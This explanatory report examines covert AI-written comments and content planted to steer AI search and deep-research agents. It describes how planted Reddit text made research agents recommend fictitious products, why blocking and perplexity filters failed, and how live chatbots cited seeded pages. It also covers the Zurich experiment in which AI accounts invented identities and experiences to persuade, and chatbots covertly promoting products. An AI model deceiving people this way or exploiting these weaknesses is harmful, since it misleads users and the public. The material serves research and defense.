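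The paper's abstract gives a range of 38 to 51 percent for reports, which matches the middle row and excludes runs where the page never appeared. Across all runs, the range is 22 to 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues also call exposure the bottleneck. This is true of citations, since Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, but for mentions, the second factor reduced Co-STORM's rate slightly more than the first.

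The agents handle search results differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its working notes, whereas OmniThink selects the passages most similar to the topic of each section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text. Results also varied by product. Once exposed to the planted text, STORM always recommended the fake roadside assistance company but never the fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more cautious about recommending an unknown cryptocurrency, though they did not test this.

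A snippet is a favorable place for a planted sentence, so the team also tested whole Reddit threads. They added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, and the planted text made up less than 4 percent of everything the agent retrieved. When the agents retrieved the planted text, Co-STORM still named the product in 53 percent of its reports, STORM in 41 percent and OmniThink in 30 percent. Surrounding the advertisement with genuine comments made it only slightly less effective, at least with these agents.

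After an early version of the paper appeared, the researchers learned that supplement forums were dealing with real spam of this kind. They ran another test using a nonexistent compound as the product and 460 questions adapted from posts on subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions and recommended the compound in 46 reports, or 10 percent of all reports. When it received the planted text, it named the product 46 percent of the time, about as often as in the earlier test. The overall rate was lower than before because the questions were more varied and one page came up for fewer of them.

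### Why the defenses fell short

The simplest defense is to block sites with user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for the agent Co-STORM, which stops attacks planted on those sites. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so its reports cited about 13 sources on average instead of 15. The reports' average score, graded by a language model from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

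The researchers argue that the loss is greater than this suggests, because the grade mostly reflects how well the text is written and takes little account of missing first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone who wants to know how Comcast treats customers who try to leave will learn more from those customers than from Comcast. But it is still only an argument, and the measured loss from blocking was small. Blocking also misses any site that lets strangers post but isn't on the list.

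A second approach is to screen each piece of text before the model uses it. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. It works against some older attacks because they insert garbled strings of characters. But here the snippets with planted text had lower perplexity than ordinary Reddit snippets, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed real people's comments and kept the advertisement. The three methods tested scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

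The team did not test whether a language model could do the screening better. They calculated only that checking every user-generated snippet would increase model calls by 7 to 11 percent, and checking every page by 33 to 61 percent. The smaller increase seems practical, so the main unknown is accuracy. A recommendation of a good restaurant looks the same whether a diner or the owner wrote it, and 404 Media quotes Zhang making a similar point about moderators, who can hardly forbid people to praise restaurants.

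The last defense was to look for something odd in the finished report. The researchers compared each manipulated report with one the same agent had written for the same question without the planted text. On one measure of similarity, the two versions scored 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 with each other. Adding a sentence about Sol Azteca changed a report far less than changing the question did. A company running a live service also couldn't make this comparison if the page was already tainted, because it would have no clean report to compare against.

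### From the laboratory to commercial systems

These experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, to write the reports. Current models are much more capable and may give less weight to a lone recommendation. The researchers also assumed that the comment stays online until an agent finds it, but a moderator may delete it first. If half of the comments disappeared before a search engine recorded them, Co-STORM's 31 percent would fall to about 15 percent, but nobody has measured how many comments survive in this setting.

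Commercial deep-research agents also differ greatly in how much they rely on forums. Zhang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini agent and OpenAI's agent the same 176 questions, without planting anything, and counted the citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1 percent of Gemini's 5,157 citations and 0.4 percent (three links) of OpenAI's 748. OpenAI's agent would have been very unlikely to cite a planted Reddit comment, though it may have retrieved pages it didn't cite.

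In October 2026 two groups published tests on live commercial systems. One group, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and wrote about it on public platforms that AI search tools often cite. Eight of ten tools cited the posts within seven days. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the eight included four tools for the English-language web, but that the tools mostly did not cite the researchers' posts on other topics.

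The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In matched comparisons, articles on a platform that the tool already favored appeared in answers sooner than articles elsewhere. The best result on a less favored platform took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog was still not cited after 40. This helps explain why marketers post on Reddit, despite its moderators, when they could publish whatever they like on their own websites.

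Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms. One AI search tool cited the vendor's material within an hour. The test shows that a buyer needs neither technical skill nor much money, but a single purchase on a topic without competitors is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) used their own web pages instead of forum posts. A data void is a subject with little or no reliable information online. The team found or created 56 of them, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page turned up in 31 percent of the answers, and in 42 percent when search engines had properly indexed its site. Only about 27 percent of the answers that used or cited the page included any warning. Asking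 in a skeptical tone helped slightly.

Guerra and colleagues give an example of how a forum comment could work with such a page. A seller invents a supplement called Ulvexa and claims on a parents' forum that nothing else helped their child. A cautious parent doesn't trust the stranger and asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe. The chatbot searches for the name and finds only what the seller has published. In this case the chatbot doesn't need to find the comment, which only has to introduce the parent to an unfamiliar name.

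Obscure products are therefore easier to promote this way. In most of the live tests, the planted material had little or no competition, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that ordinary posts can reliably steer any answer or recommendation. A seller who wants a chatbot to name its cream as the best moisturizer has to compete with thousands of existing reviews. The Cornell experiments come closer to that situation because Sol Azteca appeared alongside real restaurants, but they used simulated search results and a weaker model.

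Google says it can handle the problem. Spokesperson Jennifer Kutz told The Verge that the company's systems are designed to recognize whether user-generated content is helpful or low quality, that Reddit gets "no special preference" in its rankings, and that strong protections against manipulation also cover its AI features. She said Google has kept its results "99% spam-free for years" but gave no separate figure for AI answers. A spam rate can also count only the spam that somebody has recognized, so it misses planted comments that pass as genuine.

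Hal Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that AI search tools rely on subreddit moderators and Wikipedia editors to judge what to trust, just as companies are putting those volunteers under more strain. His coauthor Tingwei Zhang thinks the problem is more for AI companies to solve, since embarrassing answers hurt their business, but sees no easy fix.

### Hidden promotion against labeled advertising

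A company that wants to appear in a chatbot's answers can also pay openly. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT and extended it to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Wen and colleagues argue that hidden promotion will tend to beat open advertising. People discount advertisements they recognize. The model takes a planted comment as evidence and may present it as a reason to choose the product. A company that hides its interest gets a more persuasive placement without paying for an advertisement, so honest competitors lose customers unless they do the same.

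The classic example of what economists call adverse selection is the used car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, readers who can't distinguish a customer's opinion from a seller's give both the same credit. Once they learn that many recommendations were planted, they may stop trusting the genuine ones as well.

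The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Wen and colleagues offer no sales figures to show that hidden promotion earns more, and they assume that concealment is easy and rarely discovered. Honeydew Labs has suffered whether or not it was responsible for the comments, because its name now triggers a filter on r/SkincareAddiction. Maya Adivi, who moderates that forum, finds that lesser-known brands often behave worst, which fits the theory, since they have less of a reputation to lose. The swings in ChatGPT's use of Reddit also make the reward uncertain. Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Burson told Axios that brands shouldn't rely entirely on one source.

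Wen and colleagues propose that AI companies label an answer when a source behind it has a clear commercial tie. They acknowledge the objections that such labels would often be wrong and might make people distrust accurate information, so they would use only unambiguous signals, such as an affiliate link or a tag in the page's code that marks it as sponsored. A planted comment has neither, so the label would appear when a chatbot cites a review site that discloses its commissions but not when it cites a shill on Reddit. This would give sellers another reason to hide their commercial ties.

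## Do AI-written comments change opinions and purchases?

The evidence on opinions and the evidence on purchases come from two groups of studies that barely overlap. The best-known experiment with AI-written comments in a live forum measured changes of opinion, mostly in debates about politics and society. The best data on sales come from human-written fake reviews.

### The University of Zurich experiment

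The University of Zurich researchers who lost many accounts to shadow bans were working on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they award it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team ran AI-written accounts on the forum without telling anyone. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, which differed in what the writing model had to work with. The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout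 tournament of paired comparisons. A semi-automated account posted the winner after an average delay of roughly 15 minutes. A member of the team checked the comments for harmful content.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18.0% | 13–25% |
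| Community Aligned | The post, with a model given extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Knowing who the poster was made almost no difference, since 16.8 and 18.0 percent are well within each other's margin of error. Training a model on the forum's own successful comments seems to have lowered the success rate. But that condition used only a version of GPT-4o, while the other two used three different models, so the training may not be the cause.

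The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma. A marketer who posted persuasive comments could likewise build up accounts with a respectable history.

### Whether AI was really three to six times as persuasive

The researchers reported success rates three to six times the human baseline. The arithmetic is correct, but the meaning of the comparison depends on several choices behind it.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers excluded deleted posts. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger objects that deletion may depend on how the discussion went. For example, posters might be more likely to delete a thread if they felt ganged up on than if they enjoyed being proved wrong. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect.

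A worst-case calculation suggests that the discarded posts can't explain the AI comments' advantage over the human baseline. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. If none of the 583 discarded posts would have produced any, the success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 percent, still about two and a half times the human baseline. The final totals in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* give a similar rate of 7.7 percent, or 137 deltas for 1,783 comments.

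The human baseline covers all direct replies to a post, including hasty ones. Half of the AI comments that the moderators later released had at least 226 words, and Munger points out that few people put in that much work. The researchers also made a comparison with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized comments did better than 99 percent of these users, and better than 98 percent of a group of experts who had each already earned at least 30 deltas. Munger calls the percentile claim meaningless because it ignores effort. That seems too harsh, since people with 30 deltas presumably try fairly hard, though their averages also include their low-effort comments.

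The AI replies were each picked as the best of 16 drafts, but the human replies weren't, so the experiment doesn't show that a model argues better than a person who gets the same number of attempts. This hardly matters to an advertiser, because writing 16 drafts for each of 1,000 comments would cost about $4 at the prices used earlier for OpenAI's cheapest model, before the cost of ranking them.

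A delta is also a weaker sign of persuasion than it sounds. The abstract includes a thread in which someone argues that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. A commenter replies that unequal pay would cause resentment between colleagues, and the poster awards a delta for "factors that I previously ignored". Nothing in the exchange shows that the poster gave up the original view. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have volunteered to be argued with, awarding a delta takes little effort, and nobody asked them a month later what they believed. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for bots, so some of the posters they persuaded may have been bots.

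The comments probably worked at least twice as often as a typical reply, by the forum's measure. The models that wrote them are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

### Invented lives

The forum's members learned about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists some of the identities the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. The researchers had falsely told one of their models that the users had given informed consent. Alpert and Adams also write that the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on general values, and that the team switched to personalized ones without asking the board again.

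The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but said that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators disagreed. In a reply that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, they said others had already studied the risks without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. OpenAI, for example, had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The team then decided not to publish.

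The moderators released the comments, so other researchers could study them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model label 1,532 of them. The model labeled 67.2 percent as either claiming an identity or referring to someone else's. This category is broad, and one comment qualified only because it mentioned teenagers. Claims about the supposed writer, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant, appeared in 42.9 percent.

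Appeals to personal experience were even more common, at 64.7 percent, while only 3.9 percent cited formal credentials. A program wrote every comment, so any personal experience in them was made up. The percentages are approximate. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme for the experience labels. They note that in previous studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority.

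It is unclear how much the made-up lives helped. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't, and the Zurich team had no condition in which the model argued without a made-up life. Munger considers it obvious that a false story tailored to the question can beat the truth, and he may well be right, but the experiment did not test this.

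Invented experience does more damage in product advice than in a debate. A reader can weigh the argument about teachers' pay without knowing who made it. One Retraction Watch reader asked on those grounds why it should matter that an AI wrote the comments, when the effect comes from the words. But "this spray calmed my redness" reports something that happened to somebody, and if it never happened, the sentence is worthless as evidence. Readers can't test the claim by reasoning about it and would have to buy the spray to find out whether it works for them.

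### What fake reviews do to sales

Of the things researchers have tested for their effect on purchases, fake reviews are the most similar to planted comments. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues built a mock shop that looked like Amazon and sent 10,000 British adults to it in February 2020. The British consumer organization Which? funded the experiment. Each participant chose among five equally priced products of one type (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners). Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these ratings. Some participants later received the product they had picked, so they all had a reason to choose well.

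With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the bad product. Raising its average rating to 4.8 stars increased that share by 5.8 percentage points, though part of the increase may come from the product's higher place on the page, because the shop sorted products by rating. Adding fake written reviews had a similar effect, increasing the share by about 6 more points, to a little over one in five.

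One group saw deliberately sloppy fake reviews. Two were about a face cream, and in another the reviewer admitted to getting a gift in exchange. The sloppy fakes worked about as well as the more careful ones. Participants in this group were slightly less likely than those who saw honest reviews to say they had read the reviews, so many people may just take in a general impression of praise. If so, a language model's better prose makes less difference in a shop than one might expect. It probably matters more on a forum, where people come to read the comments and a moderator may read them too.

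Fake reviews had larger effects on people who shopped online more often. A warning banner with tips for spotting fake reviews cut the estimated harm by 44 percent. But every participant had to pick one of the five products and nobody paid for it, so the experiment shows how fake reviews redirect a choice, not whether they persuade someone who would otherwise have kept an old vacuum cleaner to buy a new one.

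*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examined real sales of Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The sellers offered to refund buyers after they left a five-star review. Research assistants joined the groups and recorded about 1,500 products. After recruiting began, average sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20. Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

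Amazon supplied an accidental experiment in March 2020, when it deleted reviews on a much larger scale than usual. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around that time and got little for their money. He and colleagues compared these unlucky products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times. They looked at sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by how well they sell, where a lower number is better. The estimated effect on the logarithm of the rank was −0.375. Since *e* to the power of −0.375 is about 0.69, successful recruiting left a product with a rank number about 31 percent lower than it would otherwise have had. (The manuscript gives the reduction as 45.5 percent, but that is how much higher the number would have been without the fake reviews.)

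The gain was temporary. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, sales declined after the recruiting ended, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Two months after recruiting stopped, more than 20 percent of ratings were one-star among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when it began. These buyers probably felt cheated, and they could warn later customers on the same page. Someone who buys a face spray because of a Reddit comment is less likely to return to the thread to complain.

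He and colleagues also checked whether fake reviews work better for products that people have to try before they can judge. Sales of products that buyers can assess from a description did rise less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A study of Apple's App Store in China suggests that fake reviews can help an app even when they don't persuade readers. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) examined 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps from 2018 and 2019, including reviews that Apple later removed. Doubling the number of manipulated five-star reviews was associated with a rise of 82 places in the rankings within a week. Doubling the number of manipulated one-star reviews, which competitors may have posted as sabotage, was associated with a rise of 68 places. Gu and colleagues think readers recognize fake complaints and ignore them,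 while the extra reviews still make the app more visible. Apps that are already climbing may also attract more reviews of both kinds.

Visibility works similarly on Reddit, where a busy thread can reach more people whatever its comments say. In the App Store, the effect was weaker for paid apps and turned negative after about a month.

### One early vote

Operators also buy upvotes, and a randomized experiment shows why the first few could be worth the money. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 new comments posted over five months on a news site similar to Reddit, and randomly gave some of them a single upvote or downvote. The next person to see a comment with an extra upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. An extra downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it.

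One fake vote, advertised at two cents, can therefore noticeably raise a comment's score. MIT News reports that the effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, general news or fun. Skincare could belong with either group. The experiment also measured only what readers thought of a comment, not whether a 25 percent higher score made them more likely to follow its advice.

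### When a chatbot recommends the product

Recent experiments test conversations with AI instead of comments. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

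| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% |

The increase came from telling the model to sell. Putting a book first made little difference, as did switching from a search engine to a chatbot. Labels reduced the increase, but not by a statistically significant amount. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, performed about equally well.

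Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people chose, but there is no sign that it made them want a book more. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share of people who kept a book that a chatbot had promoted was about 5 percentage points lower.

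A chatbot promoting a product has an advantage over any forum comment because it also describes all the alternatives. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot described the other books with little enthusiasm. A planted comment can disparage a rival brand, but other commenters can still praise that brand.

These results also don't carry over directly to comments that marketers plant for chatbots to find. The model in the book experiment had instructions to persuade, whereas a chatbot that picks up a Reddit comment does not. Even so, a model's summary may sell a product better than its sources do. ScienceBlog describes a study at the University of California San Diego in which 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. They said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time after reading a summary and 52 percent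 of the time after reading the original reviews. The sample is small, and the study measured what people said they would buy, not actual purchases.

### From a changed opinion to a purchase

None of these studies measures how many sales a covert AI-written comment causes. The Zurich team put machine-written comments in a real forum but counted deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. The study by He and colleagues tracked sales, but the reviews it examined came from paid people and appeared on the product's sales page. Salvi and colleagues describe the evidence on how AI steers consumers as limited.

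The 18 percent from r/ChangeMyView doesn't fill the gap, because winning an argument and selling a spray are different tasks. Someone who posts there holds an opinion and can defend it, so the reply has to overcome resistance. A person who asks about face sprays usually has no opinion of Honeydew Labs, and a comment succeeds if it gets the name onto a short list, which should make selling easier. But buying a spray takes money, unlike awarding a delta, and the weaker effect on paid apps in Gu's data suggests that people become more careful when they have to pay. The Zurich results also counted only the original poster's reaction, while most of the people a planted comment might persuade read the thread without replying, perhaps months later.

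Human-written and machine-written reviews may well have similar effects, since in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) people told real reviews from generated ones only 50.8 percent of the time. But reviews in a shop may affect people differently from comments on a forum. Researchers could study this without deceiving a real community by building a mock forum, as Akesson and colleagues built a mock shop, and letting people spend their own money after reading it. Sellers could measure the effect of comments directly by planting them for a random selection of their products and comparing sales, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

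AI-written comments could be profitable even if their effect on purchases is very small. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 comments from an unsupervised model cost $468, including accounts and votes. If the client makes $10 on each sale, 47 extra sales would cover this cost, or about one for every 21 comments.

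## What have political comment campaigns shown?

Investigators know much more about covert political comments than about those that advertise products. Government bodies publish the comments they receive, often under names that investigators can check, and a state attorney general can demand a company's internal documents. AI companies look for political campaigns among their own users and publish what they find. These records sometimes show who paid for the comments and how many people responded, information that is rarely available in commercial cases.

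### The net neutrality consultation

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). The industry group Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repeal. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

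According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six marketing companies to offer people prizes, such as gift cards, for submitting a comment. The companies instead made up the comments and attached real consumers' names without asking them. James found no evidence that the broadband firms had direct knowledge of this, although Arbel notes that James criticized the organizers for ignoring warning signs. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under fake names, and another 1.6 million came from a source that James's office could not identify.

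The industry campaign cost about 49 cents per fake comment, close to the 44 cents that Musser estimated for paid propagandists. Hardly any of that money can have gone on writing, because text was almost free even before language models. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes the search-and-replace method behind many of the FCC comments. If a sentence has eight parts and each part has three interchangeable phrasings, a simple program can produce 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of it. The industry group was paying its contractors to get real people's consent, which they did not do.

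The case also shows that originality is a poor test of sincerity. Subtracting the comments that James found to be fake leaves about 4 million. Earlier researchers, who looked only at the wording, had counted just 800,000 comments as likely to be both unique and authentic. Much of the gap may come from people who knowingly sent an advocacy group's form letter to express their own opinion.

### A thousand machine-written comments about Medicaid

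Repetitive wording exposed many of the fake FCC comments, so Weiss tested what would happen without it. In October 2019 a federal website was taking comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in 17 other states. The model generated 179,034 comments about Idaho. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

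A program on an old laptop submitted the generated comments over four days. After 897 comments, the website began refusing connections from the laptop's IP address, and the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without trouble. The generated comments made up 55 percent of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss withdrew them after the consultation closed and gave the agency a list so that it could ignore them.

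In a separate survey, 108 people who had passed a test with obviously incoherent examples tried to tell a sample of these comments from ordinary ones. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Weiss had already discarded about half of the output by hand, and the sample contained only short comments, so the survey does not show that unfiltered GPT-2 output would have fooled people, though current models need much less filtering.

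The comments included invented life stories, like those in the Zurich experiment. One was written as a social worker with 35 years' experience, and another as a parent whose daughter was laid off a week after her termination, a contradiction that apparently went unnoticed.

Variety matters more here than it did in the net neutrality campaign because a federal agency must consider every relevant comment but can disregard duplicates. Weiss points out that courts had already blocked similar Medicaid changes in three states over a failure to consider public objections. One comment with a new and relevant argument can therefore carry more weight than a million copies of an old one, at least in law. A false personal story is a bigger problem because officials may treat it as evidence of how a rule affects people.

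### The California air quality campaigns

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have favored electric heaters over gas ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though its agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organized the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns.

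A *Los Angeles Times* investigation made the case famous as an example of AI in lobbying. Government Technology republished it as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the evidence does not establish that AI wrote the comments or that they swayed the decision. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that his company offers it for personalizing messages, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

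It is also unclear whether the named senders agreed to the emails, which matters more. Clevinger said that his company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 genuine emails would require about 4 percent of them to respond, which is not absurd. But Takemura reports that several messages in different people's names came from one CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written.

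District staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample probably was not random, since people have more reason to reply if they did not write the email sent in their name.

Insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so a small influence could have been enough. The board also faced other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, many residents objected to the cost, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference".

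Similar disputes have followed elsewhere. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, opposing a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Green writes for DeSmog, a site that campaigns on climate issues.

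New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that about 60 percent were copies of one letter supporting the permit. The copies came from about 9,000 internet addresses, and several residents and officials have said somebody used their names without permission. About 4,700 other comments, mostly against the permit, came from just 17 addresses. Torrez said his findings did not establish who was behind any particular comment. He made no finding that AI wrote the comments, and form letters can be written and copied without it.

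In most of these cases, the borrowed name matters more than the wording. A regulator wants to know what residents think, so an operator needs residents' names, and an investigator can then call those residents. The account that praised Honeydew Labs on r/SkincareAddiction had only a username, and if no customer is behind such an account, nobody will report a stolen identity.

### What OpenAI has found on social media

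OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned for using ChatGPT in covert campaigns. Of these reports, *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes the case closest to planting product comments commercially, because OpenAI linked the accounts to a marketing firm in the Philippines, Comm&Sense Inc. The firm had not responded to a request for comment from the *Inquirer*, a Philippine newspaper, when Asia News Network published *OpenAI bans Philippine users behind pro-government drive*.

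The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Most comments praised President Bongbong Marcos or attacked the vice president, Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos on five channels that the operators themselves ran. On Facebook, the comments appeared under stories from ordinary news outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the campaign, and a minority of the content they generated was ordinary commercial marketing. OpenAI thought this was consistent with a public relations firm working for several clients.

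They posted thousands of comments. Of those OpenAI found, most had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. OpenAI's later reports on covert campaigns include *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). These three reports and the one on High Five rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, with 1 for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread.

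| Campaign and date of report | What the operators generated | Engagement OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five, June 2025 | Very short comments on Philippine politics | Fewer than ten reactions per comment, usually none | 2 |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post, but regional news sites ran some articles | Low 4 |
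| Fish Food, February 2026 | Pro-Russian posts in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from a single batch | High 3 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, and Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Comments and images from Chinese operators about American electricity prices and trade policy | Little or none | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting a supposed research institute, and replies to Substack users | Few views for most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |

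The ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Trolling Stone has the highest rating because of its articles in the news, although its comments did poorly. Some of those comments appeared under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music and complained about how the cult leader was treated, to which another user replied "eh????"

The Fish Food case is the best clue to why some posts do well. An operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. That seems right, although the posts also differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment. The conclusion also fits the earlier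 cost estimate for product comments, in which accounts cost far more than generated text.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches misuse and that the misuse does little harm. It also had a stake in the debate covered by its June report, because it needs data centers and the Chinese campaign was criticizing them. The company did describe the debate as legitimate and reported that the campaign had almost no effect on it.

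### Whether the exposed campaigns are typical

The cases OpenAI has reported, in which covert AI comments mostly failed, may understate how well such comments work. OpenAI can report only on people who used its service and were caught, and they may be less skilled than those it missed. Suppose that 90 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 10 are skilled, and that investigators expose half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. They will publish 46 cases, only one of them skilled. Readers will conclude that skilled campaigns hardly exist, although nine are still running.

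The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year operators would run models on their own machines, where AI companies could not see them. He was partly right. The February 2026 report describes an effort linked to Chinese police that had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Yet the two Chinese campaigns in the June report still used ChatGPT, for reasons OpenAI could not explain, even though their operators had to disguise their location to reach it.

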